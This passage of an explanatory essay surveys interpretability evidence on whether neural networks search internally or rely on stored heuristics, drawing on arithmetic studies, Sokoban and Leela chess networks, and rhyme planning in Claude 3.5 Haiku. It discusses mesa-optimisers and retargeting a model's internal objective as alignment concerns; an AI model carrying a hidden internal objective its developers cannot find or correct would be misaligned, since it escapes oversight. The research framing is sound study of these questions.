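There is also evidence that newer models use heuristics. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. An exact method converts both quantities to the same unit. A cruder one weighs the larger number, which favours 110 cm, against the larger unit, which favours 1.2 m. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were nearly equal.

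An imprecise conversion could also cause mistakes on close pairs, so the researchers tested which cues best predicted the models' preferences. For close pairs of metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, two crude cues, which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit, together explained 76% of the variation in preferences. The exact difference in length explained 2%. The 2% is low partly because the exact difference hardly varies among close pairs, but the crude cues should not have predicted the preferences so well if the model had converted the lengths exactly. Changing the activations that carried these cues also shifted the model's answers in the expected direction.

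Both experiments bear on the compression argument, because a short, general procedure exists for each task but training produced a collection of cruder rules. Neither experiment tested for search, since subtraction and unit conversion don't require a model to compare candidate answers. Subtraction may also be an unfavourable case, because the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied read a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit as people do. The researchers warn that models with single-digit tokens might behave differently. They also warn that they could only recognise heuristics that made sense to a human observer.

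Sodium acknowledges that the wider evidence has a similar bias, because simple heuristics are easier to find than complex data structures. A more serious weakness of the view is that a large enough bag of heuristics can describe almost any computation. A commenter on the post cited tests in which GPT-4 decoded messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did especially well with a shift of 13, the most common one online, as one would expect if it used stored heuristics. But it also did better with small shifts than with large ones, which the commenter took to suggest that it was following a general procedure with occasional slips. Sodium replied that the same pattern would appear if the model had a heuristic for moving one letter forward and could chain it only a limited number of times.

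The hypothesis is also compatible with search. Sodium allows that a model may plan, and proposes only that its planning consists of heuristics. A chess engine likewise consists of simple operations on numbers, and it still compares moves. Evidence could refute only the claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics, of which each forward pass may use a thousand to a million. Whether a model searches depends on whether some of these heuristics represent alternatives and others score them.

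### Models that reason at length

OpenAI's o-series models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, seemed to undermine the efficiency argument. One critic called Shah's remark about the inefficiency of search ironic in retrospect. Developers were now paying for much more computation per answer, which the critic thought the models used to generate many lines of thought and discard the bad ones. The critic also thought such a search would be easy to retarget by changing either the prompt or whatever evaluates the results.

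Shah stood by his remark. He had expected for years that early powerful systems would be expensive to run, and thought it obvious that longer thinking could improve results. He considered this use of longer thinking very different from a model explicitly representing a goal that developers could find and replace. He seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would have such a goal, and was uncertain about the superintelligent systems that might follow.

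He agreed that people can redirect these systems through the prompt or the evaluator, but pointed out that a prompt redirects any chatbot. If this stayed true up to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment was not a problem after all. He considers that plausible, but proposals such as retargeting the search are meant for the case where alignment is a problem.

The budget argument applies to a single forward pass, and long reasoning uses many passes. The essay's example network performs 5 billion multiply-adds for one token but 50 trillion for a 10,000-token chain of thought, enough to run 100 full passes on each of 100 candidates. A model could therefore rely on heuristics to produce each token and still carry out a search in the text it writes. Millidge had already described chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimisation.

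## The view that no simple algorithm describes a foundation model

Some researchers doubt that any account as simple as search or stored heuristics describes how a foundation model works. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. It might use a different mechanism for each task, or mix parts of several algorithms so thoroughly that nobody could separate them. These researchers accept that a neural network can learn a clean algorithm, but the best-known example is a small network that learned only modular addition.

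### A clean algorithm for one task

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

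The network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and scores every possible answer c by how well its angle matches the total. At frequency k, the score is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that was wrong by one would still score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer that was wrong by one would score about −2.

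This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The network has learned a clean algorithm, but it is hardly a search, because the network scores the 113 answers much as an image classifier scores labels, by calculating one total and comparing it with stored values.

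Language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly than Nanda and colleagues' network. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied subtracted with a collection of heuristics. One possible reason is that a foundation model must share its capacity among many tasks. Another is that language models are trained differently. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,800 or so pairs 40,000 times, and weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the network did not grok. Developers of language models seldom repeat examples nearly as often, so a clean algorithm may depend on conditions that their training doesn't provide.

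Even on a single task, small changes to a network's design can lead to a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention added angles, which they call the Clock algorithm. A network with fixed attention took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle and computed the answer from its direction, which they call the Pizza algorithm. This method has trouble with numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. The network used several circles with different spacings, which reduced this problem. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left and 91.4% with three. If networks this small can solve one problem in different ways, there is little reason to expect a foundation model to solve thousands of problems in the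 same way.

However, an algorithm can look complicated because researchers are describing it badly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that different networks trained on modular addition share one algorithm at a more abstract level. Networks that learn modular multiplication also looked complicated at first, because they seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked that way because researchers analyzed them with a mathematical tool suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition by working with exponents. For instance, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

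The variety of tasks a foundation model performs is a strong argument against the claim that one algorithm describes the entire model, but few people need that claim. No single algorithm describes a phone either, but it still runs a search when its owner asks for directions. A model could contain a search and use it only for some tasks. It could even override the search's result, as one chess network does with its look-ahead.

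### Optimisation without a separate module

A search might also be impossible to separate from the rest of the network. A group of alignment researchers who had expected mesa-optimisers to contain something like a tree search came to think this unlikely. They compared a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster has no time for a proper search and relies on heuristics, many of them from longer searches in earlier games. The move therefore approximates the result of a search, although the grandmaster may examine few alternatives or none.

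These researchers called an algorithm "clean" if a programmer could easily write it down or if it repeats the same simple step. Transformers are poorly suited to repeating a step in this way within a forward pass. They can also store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. The group argued that this favours compressed heuristics and doing several steps at once. They expected networks to combine heuristics with fragments of optimisation procedures, and to get better at optimising gradually. If so, there would be no clear moment when a model started to search, and findings from small networks might not carry over to large ones.

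They also made falsifiable predictions. One was about the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Dynamic programming, a standard solution, finds the best choice for small limits and uses those results to solve larger ones. They predicted that networks trained on small versions of the problem would not rediscover this method, and that a language model would use different circuits for chess and Go, although one tree-search algorithm could play both.

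A critic replied that a network could well learn dynamic programming if it has more layers than the weight limit has units. The critic also thought superposition could favour search, because a network that fits many functions into each layer has room to repeat some of them. One member of the group was unsure about superposition, but said that finding dynamic programming in a network that deep would change their mind considerably.

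Even if the group is right about the structure, a model could run a search without having a separate module for it. The algorithm for modular addition is spread across the network's embeddings, attention, feed-forward block and output weights, but Nanda and colleagues could describe and test it. A search spread out like this would be harder to find and much harder to retarget.

The group thought the yes-or-no question mattered less than whether a model could make long-term plans with catastrophic results. Their scale ran from a language model that reasons step by step, to one with a memory it can write to, to a system that simulates much of the world and searches over the outcomes. This is a sensible way to rank dangers, but knowing how a model chooses is still necessary.

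### Descriptions that fit anything

If "search" can include fragments of optimisation, it may include almost everything. The same group pointed out that an attention layer arguably searches, because it scans many positions and gives some more weight than others. They thought attention might satisfy the definition, but that calling it search was an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

The description "Bayesian inference" has the same problem. One participant in an online discussion of optimisation observed that the theory has so many adjustable parts that almost any successful algorithm can be described as approximating it. Suppose a model sees three heads in four coin tosses and gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads. This matches a Bayesian who started as if they had already seen three heads and three tails, since (3 + 3)/(6 + 4) = 0.6. A forecast of 70% would have matched a Bayesian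 who started with half a head and half a tail. The description only becomes informative once the prior is fixed. With the first prior, 30 heads in 40 tosses should give a forecast of 33/46, or about 72%, so a model that still gave 60% would not be reasoning from that prior.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result for claims about a network's internal structure. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then use activation patching to check whether changing that part affects the output as changing the variable would. Sutter and colleagues show that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm if the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated.

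They demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". An untrained model cannot do this, but with a flexible enough matching function, the models passed the test 100% of the time, because the function supplied the structure that the researchers were supposed to find in the network.

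Allowing only linear functions prevents this, but it could miss a real algorithm, since there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated the function may be. But they found that trained models needed simpler functions than untrained ones, so a match that needs only a simple function still provides some evidence.

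A description of a model's algorithm is therefore informative only if it rules something out. At a minimum, the test for the description should fail on an untrained network, and the description should predict something that a rival does not. If a model searches, changing its internal scores should change its choice accordingly, and removing the best candidate should make it choose the runner-up. If its evaluator overrates a certain kind of candidate, considering more candidates should make it wrongly choose that kind more often. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a stored rule, which has no set of candidates to change.

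### Good predictions from the wrong algorithm

A model's success at a task is also poor evidence that it uses the algorithm people expect. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is what it tends to assume when the data leave several answers open. Unlike probes that read activations, this one relies only on behaviour. Researchers choose a world model, which is a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. They fine-tune the network on a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state, test how it extrapolates to new inputs, and repeat this with many datasets.

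For example, suppose a token moves along a line of five squares, starting at the first. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second square. If the network has learned to track position, it should give the same output for both sequences whenever the output depends only on position. One score measures how consistently the network treats sequences that end in the same state. A second measures how well it distinguishes sequences that end in different states, because a network that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score on the first.

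In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting that a planet would stay where it was.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose outputs were simple functions of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

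They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They used symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit data, to analyse the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different law each time. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Symbolic regression found Newton's law for all five samples when it was applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaved as if it had learned heuristics for particular tasks rather than a single law.

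Symbolic regression has to return some formula, so the strange formulas show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network calculated cosines of cosines. The probe also tests only the world model that researchers specify, a limitation that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. The network could have used another simple method, just as Kepler described orbits very accurately as ellipses before Newton explained them with forces.

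Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens' vectors started out random, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its vector had an R² of 0.86, which Liu and colleagues considered too imprecise for calculating distances and therefore forces.

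Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data to make predictions more stable. These transformers learned to fit ellipses to a planet's past positions. When Liu and colleagues also limited attention to the most recent positions, the transformers developed representations of forces. Predicting motion with Newton's laws requires only the last two positions if the time steps are short, whereas fitting an ellipse works better with a longer history. Transformers can therefore learn either method, and the original result does not show a general limit on what they can learn. But Liu and colleagues chose settings that suit planetary motion, and developers of a general language model cannot choose settings to suit every subject in its training text.

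Results from the board game Othello are also mixed. The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, yet on the probe it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. It tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. But when trained to identify which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without earlier training on Othello. It had learned something useful about the board, although the untrained transformer's probe scores were at least as high.

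Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at only 10 of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most results were poor. However, the prompt did not mention that these values were forces, so a model that had learned Newton's law could still have failed to identify it as relevant.

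None of these experiments tested for search, but they weaken the argument that a model must be searching if it does well on problems that people solve by searching.

### The case for looking for algorithms

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should respond to this uncertainty by studying algorithms more systematically. They think the field has put too much effort into making models larger and too little into learning how models solve problems. Their programme, AlgEval, starts with hypotheses about which algorithm a model might use. Researchers would build a library of basic operations, such as copying a token or detecting a duplicate, and simple tasks that require them. They would then study how models combine these operations, and use ablation to check that each one matters. A foundation model with no simple overall algorithm might still be understandable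 as a combination of simple parts.

Their case study shows how difficult this is. They gave Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters a description of rooms connected in a small tree, and asked whether a given path was valid. They compared the models' activations with two textbook algorithms, depth-first search and breadth-first search, which checks every room one step away before going further. They assumed that each layer might carry out one step, and took the two rooms with the most similar representations in a layer as that layer's step. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in sequence, and 24% matched depth-first search. The larger model did not match either algorithm more closely than the smaller one did.

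The attention patterns were more regular. In the smaller model, the final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and to rooms on the wrong path in only three. Attention to the goal peaked around layers 13 and 14. Eberle and colleagues suggest that the model gradually focuses on the path to the goal rather than exploring the whole tree.

These results count against the two textbook algorithms only if each layer carries out one step. A transformer that doubled its look-ahead with each layer could search and still fail the comparison. The attention patterns are equally hard to interpret, since a model could attend to the right path because it had compared the paths or because it had learned to follow links back from the goal. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by, for example, altering the activations for a room on the wrong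 path and checking whether the model began to treat that path as the better one.

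## Search and look-ahead in networks trained on games

Researchers have already run this kind of experiment on networks that play games, altering an option inside the network to see whether its choice changes. Games suit the purpose because the rules are fixed and a good plan is easy to recognise. The results show that ordinary training can produce a network that plans ahead. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the network's procedure has most of the parts of a search. In chess, the evidence that a network compares alternatives is weaker, and the network sometimes rejects the move that its look-ahead supports.

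### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it learned without a separate simulator of the game. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

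The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that suits the task. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move, which makes it recurrent, unlike a transformer.

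The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 that store planned moves, which they call path channels. A high value at one square of a "box right" channel means the next box on that square will go right. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "box down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "box right" channel is active at the next two.

The network builds such a route as follows:

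1. It activates path channels next to the boxes and targets, which gives it the beginnings and ends of possible routes.
2. It extends these segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so a route usually turns only when it cannot go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from passing through them.
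4. When a route reaches a dead end, the negative value spreads back along it and weakens it, so that another route can take over. This works as backtracking.
5. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains active.

In one large level, the network extended a route backwards from the target. At a junction, the route continued straight, hit a wall, turned right and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back from the second wall, the other branch at the junction became active, and that branch met the route extending forwards from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept its first route and planned to push the box through the wall.

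Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels for moves up to about 10 steps ahead and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

Gradient descent found this procedure easily. The mutual suppression in its last step appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, and the researchers found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. This weakens the worry that a search is useless until most of its parts are in place, at least for a design that makes the parts easy to learn. The DRC applies the same weights at every square and every repetition, so it only has to learn once how to extend a route.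 The procedure also works on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. On much larger boards, the routes fade before they connect, but the network solved one 40-by-40 level after the researchers strengthened the weights that maintain the routes.

### Do the plans control the moves?

A network could represent a plan without using it, so both groups that studied the DRC intervened on its activations. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%. To test backtracking, they took cases from 512 levels where a planned move had faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This kept the planned move active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term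 channels, where negative values also have other functions.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC network. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers read the plans with linear probes, each given only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. One type of probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and, if so, in which direction. The other predicted from which direction the player would next enter the square. Both types did far better than probes given the board itself.

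Some of the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from visualizing them. In some levels, the probes showed the network planning an obvious route that was blocked, then replacing it with a longer one that worked. The plans also improved with time. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, giving it 15 extra runs through its layers, the plans read by the probes predicted its later actions steadily better. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting only once it represented plans reasonably well.

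For the third condition, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box the player had to push, and made 200 versions of each type. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the player's route and 80.6% for the box's route. Adding random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

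These interventions show that the stored plan controls what the network does over many moves. They tell us less about how it compares routes, because the researchers suppressed one route and promoted the other at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found better evidence of a comparison in a level they designed with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, then the slightly stronger one silenced the other. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

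### Which parts of a search are present

Most of the parts of a search have a counterpart in the Sokoban network, although none of them is as complete as in a textbook algorithm:

| Part of a search | What the network has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Pieces of routes in the path channels | A list of complete plans |
| Transition model | Weights that link a push to the square it leads to, and negative values at obstacles | A full simulation of the game |
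| Rule for exploring | Straight on before turning, with several routes growing at once | A known rule for switching between boxes |
| Evaluator | The strength of a route's activation | A measure of the route's length |
| Selection rule | The strongest direction at a square suppresses the rest | A single comparison of whole plans |

The evaluator is the weakest match. A route's strength depends on whether it runs into obstacles and whether it connects a box to a target, so the network does score candidate routes by their properties. But since every step loses 0.1 points, a good evaluator would also rate shorter routes higher, and this one doesn't track length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because routes grow at a fixed speed and the shorter one connects first.

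Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by filling the network's memory with two unfinished routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route, which requires at least six extra pushes and so lowers the score by at least 0.6 points. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter.

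They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and therefore that such systems exist. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires internal search, for which the case is good, and an explicitly represented objective, for which it is weaker. The network has channels that mark the targets, and its path channels behave somewhat like value estimates. But its preference for short routes exists only in the timing of the process, so nobody could find and change it like a goal written into a program.

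Their account of the network is also incomplete, because it does not explain how the network alternates between boxes to save steps or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built to play well rather than for research, and it normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network without the search. They examined its policy, the part that gives each legal move a probability in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats tokens. Without the search, it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

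In Millidge's terms, this policy is an amortised optimiser, because it learned to reproduce the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela. It could do so with heuristics alone. To find positions where heuristics would probably fail, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve, and kept those that the full network got right, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

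If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though the rook has not moved yet. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They changed the board slightly in a way that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, then copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential square, apart from that one, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, would have reduced it only to about 37%.

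They also found a route by which this information reaches the decision. One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting only the relevant weight to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of its future square, the effect was at least as large in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A simple probe identified with 92% accuracy the square where the player's second move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

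A critic replied that the network might only recognise patterns that span several moves. The critic tested this on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with one winning move, by comparing the network's chosen move with its separate estimate of who would win. The network found the first move in just over half of the problems. But even when it found the start of a forced checkmate, it put White's chance of winning at only about 40%, compared with about 30% when it missed the move. Problems with longer checkmates were no harder for the network, although they would be harder for a person or program calculating ahead.

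One of the researchers responded that composed problems are so hard that the network probably gets many first moves right by luck. The filter with the weaker network was meant to prevent this. The same researcher thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The patching results are hard to explain unless the network represents future moves in a way that affects its current move. But the results come from unusually tactical positions and don't show how often the network relies on look-ahead. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

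Look-ahead along a single line is also not enough to count as search, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their work and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly by position. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, which suggests that it has candidate lines but not that it chooses among them by score.

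### Correct moves that the network overrides

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines whether the same network plays the moves that its look-ahead supports. It adapts the logit lens to read a ranking of moves after every layer. The rankings make sense as chess. In one example, the network first ranked captures highest, then checks, and only at the end the winning knight sacrifice. Playing strength rose from a rating of 1,082 after the eleventh layer to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 at the output.

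In many puzzles, however, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer but no longer did by the end. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. To ensure that the network could play the winning line, they included a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and in about half of those the player gives checkmate on their second move.

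Some early layers could find the solution by luck, because they rank captures and checks highly and puzzle solutions are often one or the other. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, which an earlier layer solved but the final output did not, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention block. In those puzzles, it lost first place only in the final feed-forward block.

Repeating the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles gave similar results. The landing square of the player's second move again had an outsized effect, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In puzzles where patching had found look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the single attention weight between the two landing squares removed the move from first place 29.9% of the time. Look-ahead therefore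 contributed to the correct ranking, though the ranking may have had other causes in many of the remaining puzzles.

The network usually replaces the correct move with a safer one. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network plays a quiet move instead. To measure caution, the researchers used formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats by the opponent. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats, while late layers gave increasing weight to safety.

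They tested this explanation by steering the network. A single change to the activations just before the last layer, which reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen this setting on a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, where the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved without steering. Steering in random directions helped much less.

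This is good evidence that caution contributes to the override. But in the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering must therefore do more than uncover moves the network had already found, perhaps because playing boldly is a good policy in puzzles regardless of what the network has calculated.

Training would have rewarded the correct move in these positions if they had come up. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on each puzzle, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to that move. They think it more likely that the network plays the safe move because caution works well in the games it learned from, and that this preference carries over to rare positions where it is a mistake.

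The full engine corrects most of these mistakes. With a budget of one node, it simply plays the policy's top move. The researchers ran it with larger budgets, using either the final layer's ranking of moves or the ranking just before it to guide the search:

| Search budget (nodes) | Forgotten puzzles solved, final ranking | Forgotten puzzles solved, ranking before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
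| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The last layer increases the computation needed to solve forgotten puzzles, but removing it would do more harm than good. The ranking before that layer puts the correct move first in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the network normally solves.

Besides the policy, which chooses moves, Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the player better chances after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. In those puzzles, an external search that used the value head to compare the two resulting positions would have picked the correct move. The policy evidently does not choose moves by making an accurate version of this comparison, even though the two outputs share the same 15 layers.

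### Containing an algorithm and being described by it

These results distinguish containing an algorithm from being described by one. A network contains an algorithm if some of its activations carry out the algorithm's steps and affect the output. The algorithm describes the network if its result predicts what the network will do over a stated range of inputs. Evidence from patching and ablation indicates that Leela's policy contains look-ahead. But even if that look-ahead found the solution in all 32,249 puzzles, forgotten and solved combined, the rule "the network plays the move that its look-ahead finds" would be wrong in 8,648 of them, or 27%.

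Because of this gap, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a network has no search. Someone who looked only at the moves would count the forgotten puzzles as failures to look ahead. Finding a search is also weak evidence that the network will act on the result, since someone who looked only at the tenth layer would expect the network to solve those puzzles. A late stage that overrides earlier ones can also reject a good answer, which matters for any system meant to reject bad ones.

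By contrast, the description "it takes the shortest route" predicts the Sokoban network's behaviour well in ordinary levels, but nothing in the network measures length. The description failed when the researchers gave the longer route a head start. Predicting how a network will behave in unfamiliar conditions requires understanding its mechanism as well as having a description that fits its usual behaviour.

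Finding a model's search may therefore not be enough for Wentworth's proposal to retarget it. Bush and colleagues redirected the Sokoban network by editing its plans, which worked because its moves follow from them. If developers gave the look-ahead in a network like Leela's a new goal, the preferences in the last layer could still override the moves that served that goal.

### How far the results carry

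Both networks are small compared with current language models. Leela's network has about as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each network also learned only one game, with exact rules and a clear result, in which planning ahead is unusually useful. In most of a language model's tasks, a good next token may not depend on anything like a plan.

The evidence of search is stronger in the DRC than in Leela's network, but the DRC is less like a language model. It can run its layers again and keep an unfinished plan between moves, which a transformer can't do within a forward pass. Recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it. Leela's network has no recurrence either, and it looks ahead, but nobody has shown that it carries out the full sequence of generating alternatives, scoring them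 and choosing by score.

Plans were also easier to look for in both games than in text, because each square of the board has its own place in the network. Researchers could guess where a planned move would be and test that place directly. In a language model's forward pass, they first have to work out where the model would store a plan, because a sentence it has not yet written has no place of its own.

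## Planning inside a single forward pass

Rhyming poetry gets around part of this difficulty. The second line of a couplet has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first, so researchers know roughly which word a model might prepare, and the line break is a natural place to look for it. The model could also prepare nothing and find a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, which researchers call improvisation.

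Studies of language models often use "planning" to mean several different things. A model looks ahead if it represents a later word and uses it to choose the present one, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. It plans if the same representation also causes the later word to appear. It searches only if it represents several possible words, scores them and uses the scores to pick one. A model can plan without searching, for example by representing one later word without comparing it with others.

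### A rhyme prepared before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out when "rabbit" entered the computation, the researchers used a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward blocks from a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a word or a sound.

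At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then strengthened features linked to comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line.

The researchers tested this by editing the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes the line's construction as well as its ending. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. With "green" added after a first line about clouds and rain, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green". In the carrot couplet, the edit worked only at the line break.

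This is good evidence of planning, because the edits changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. The evidence also consists of a small number of examples from a proprietary model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it, as *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out.

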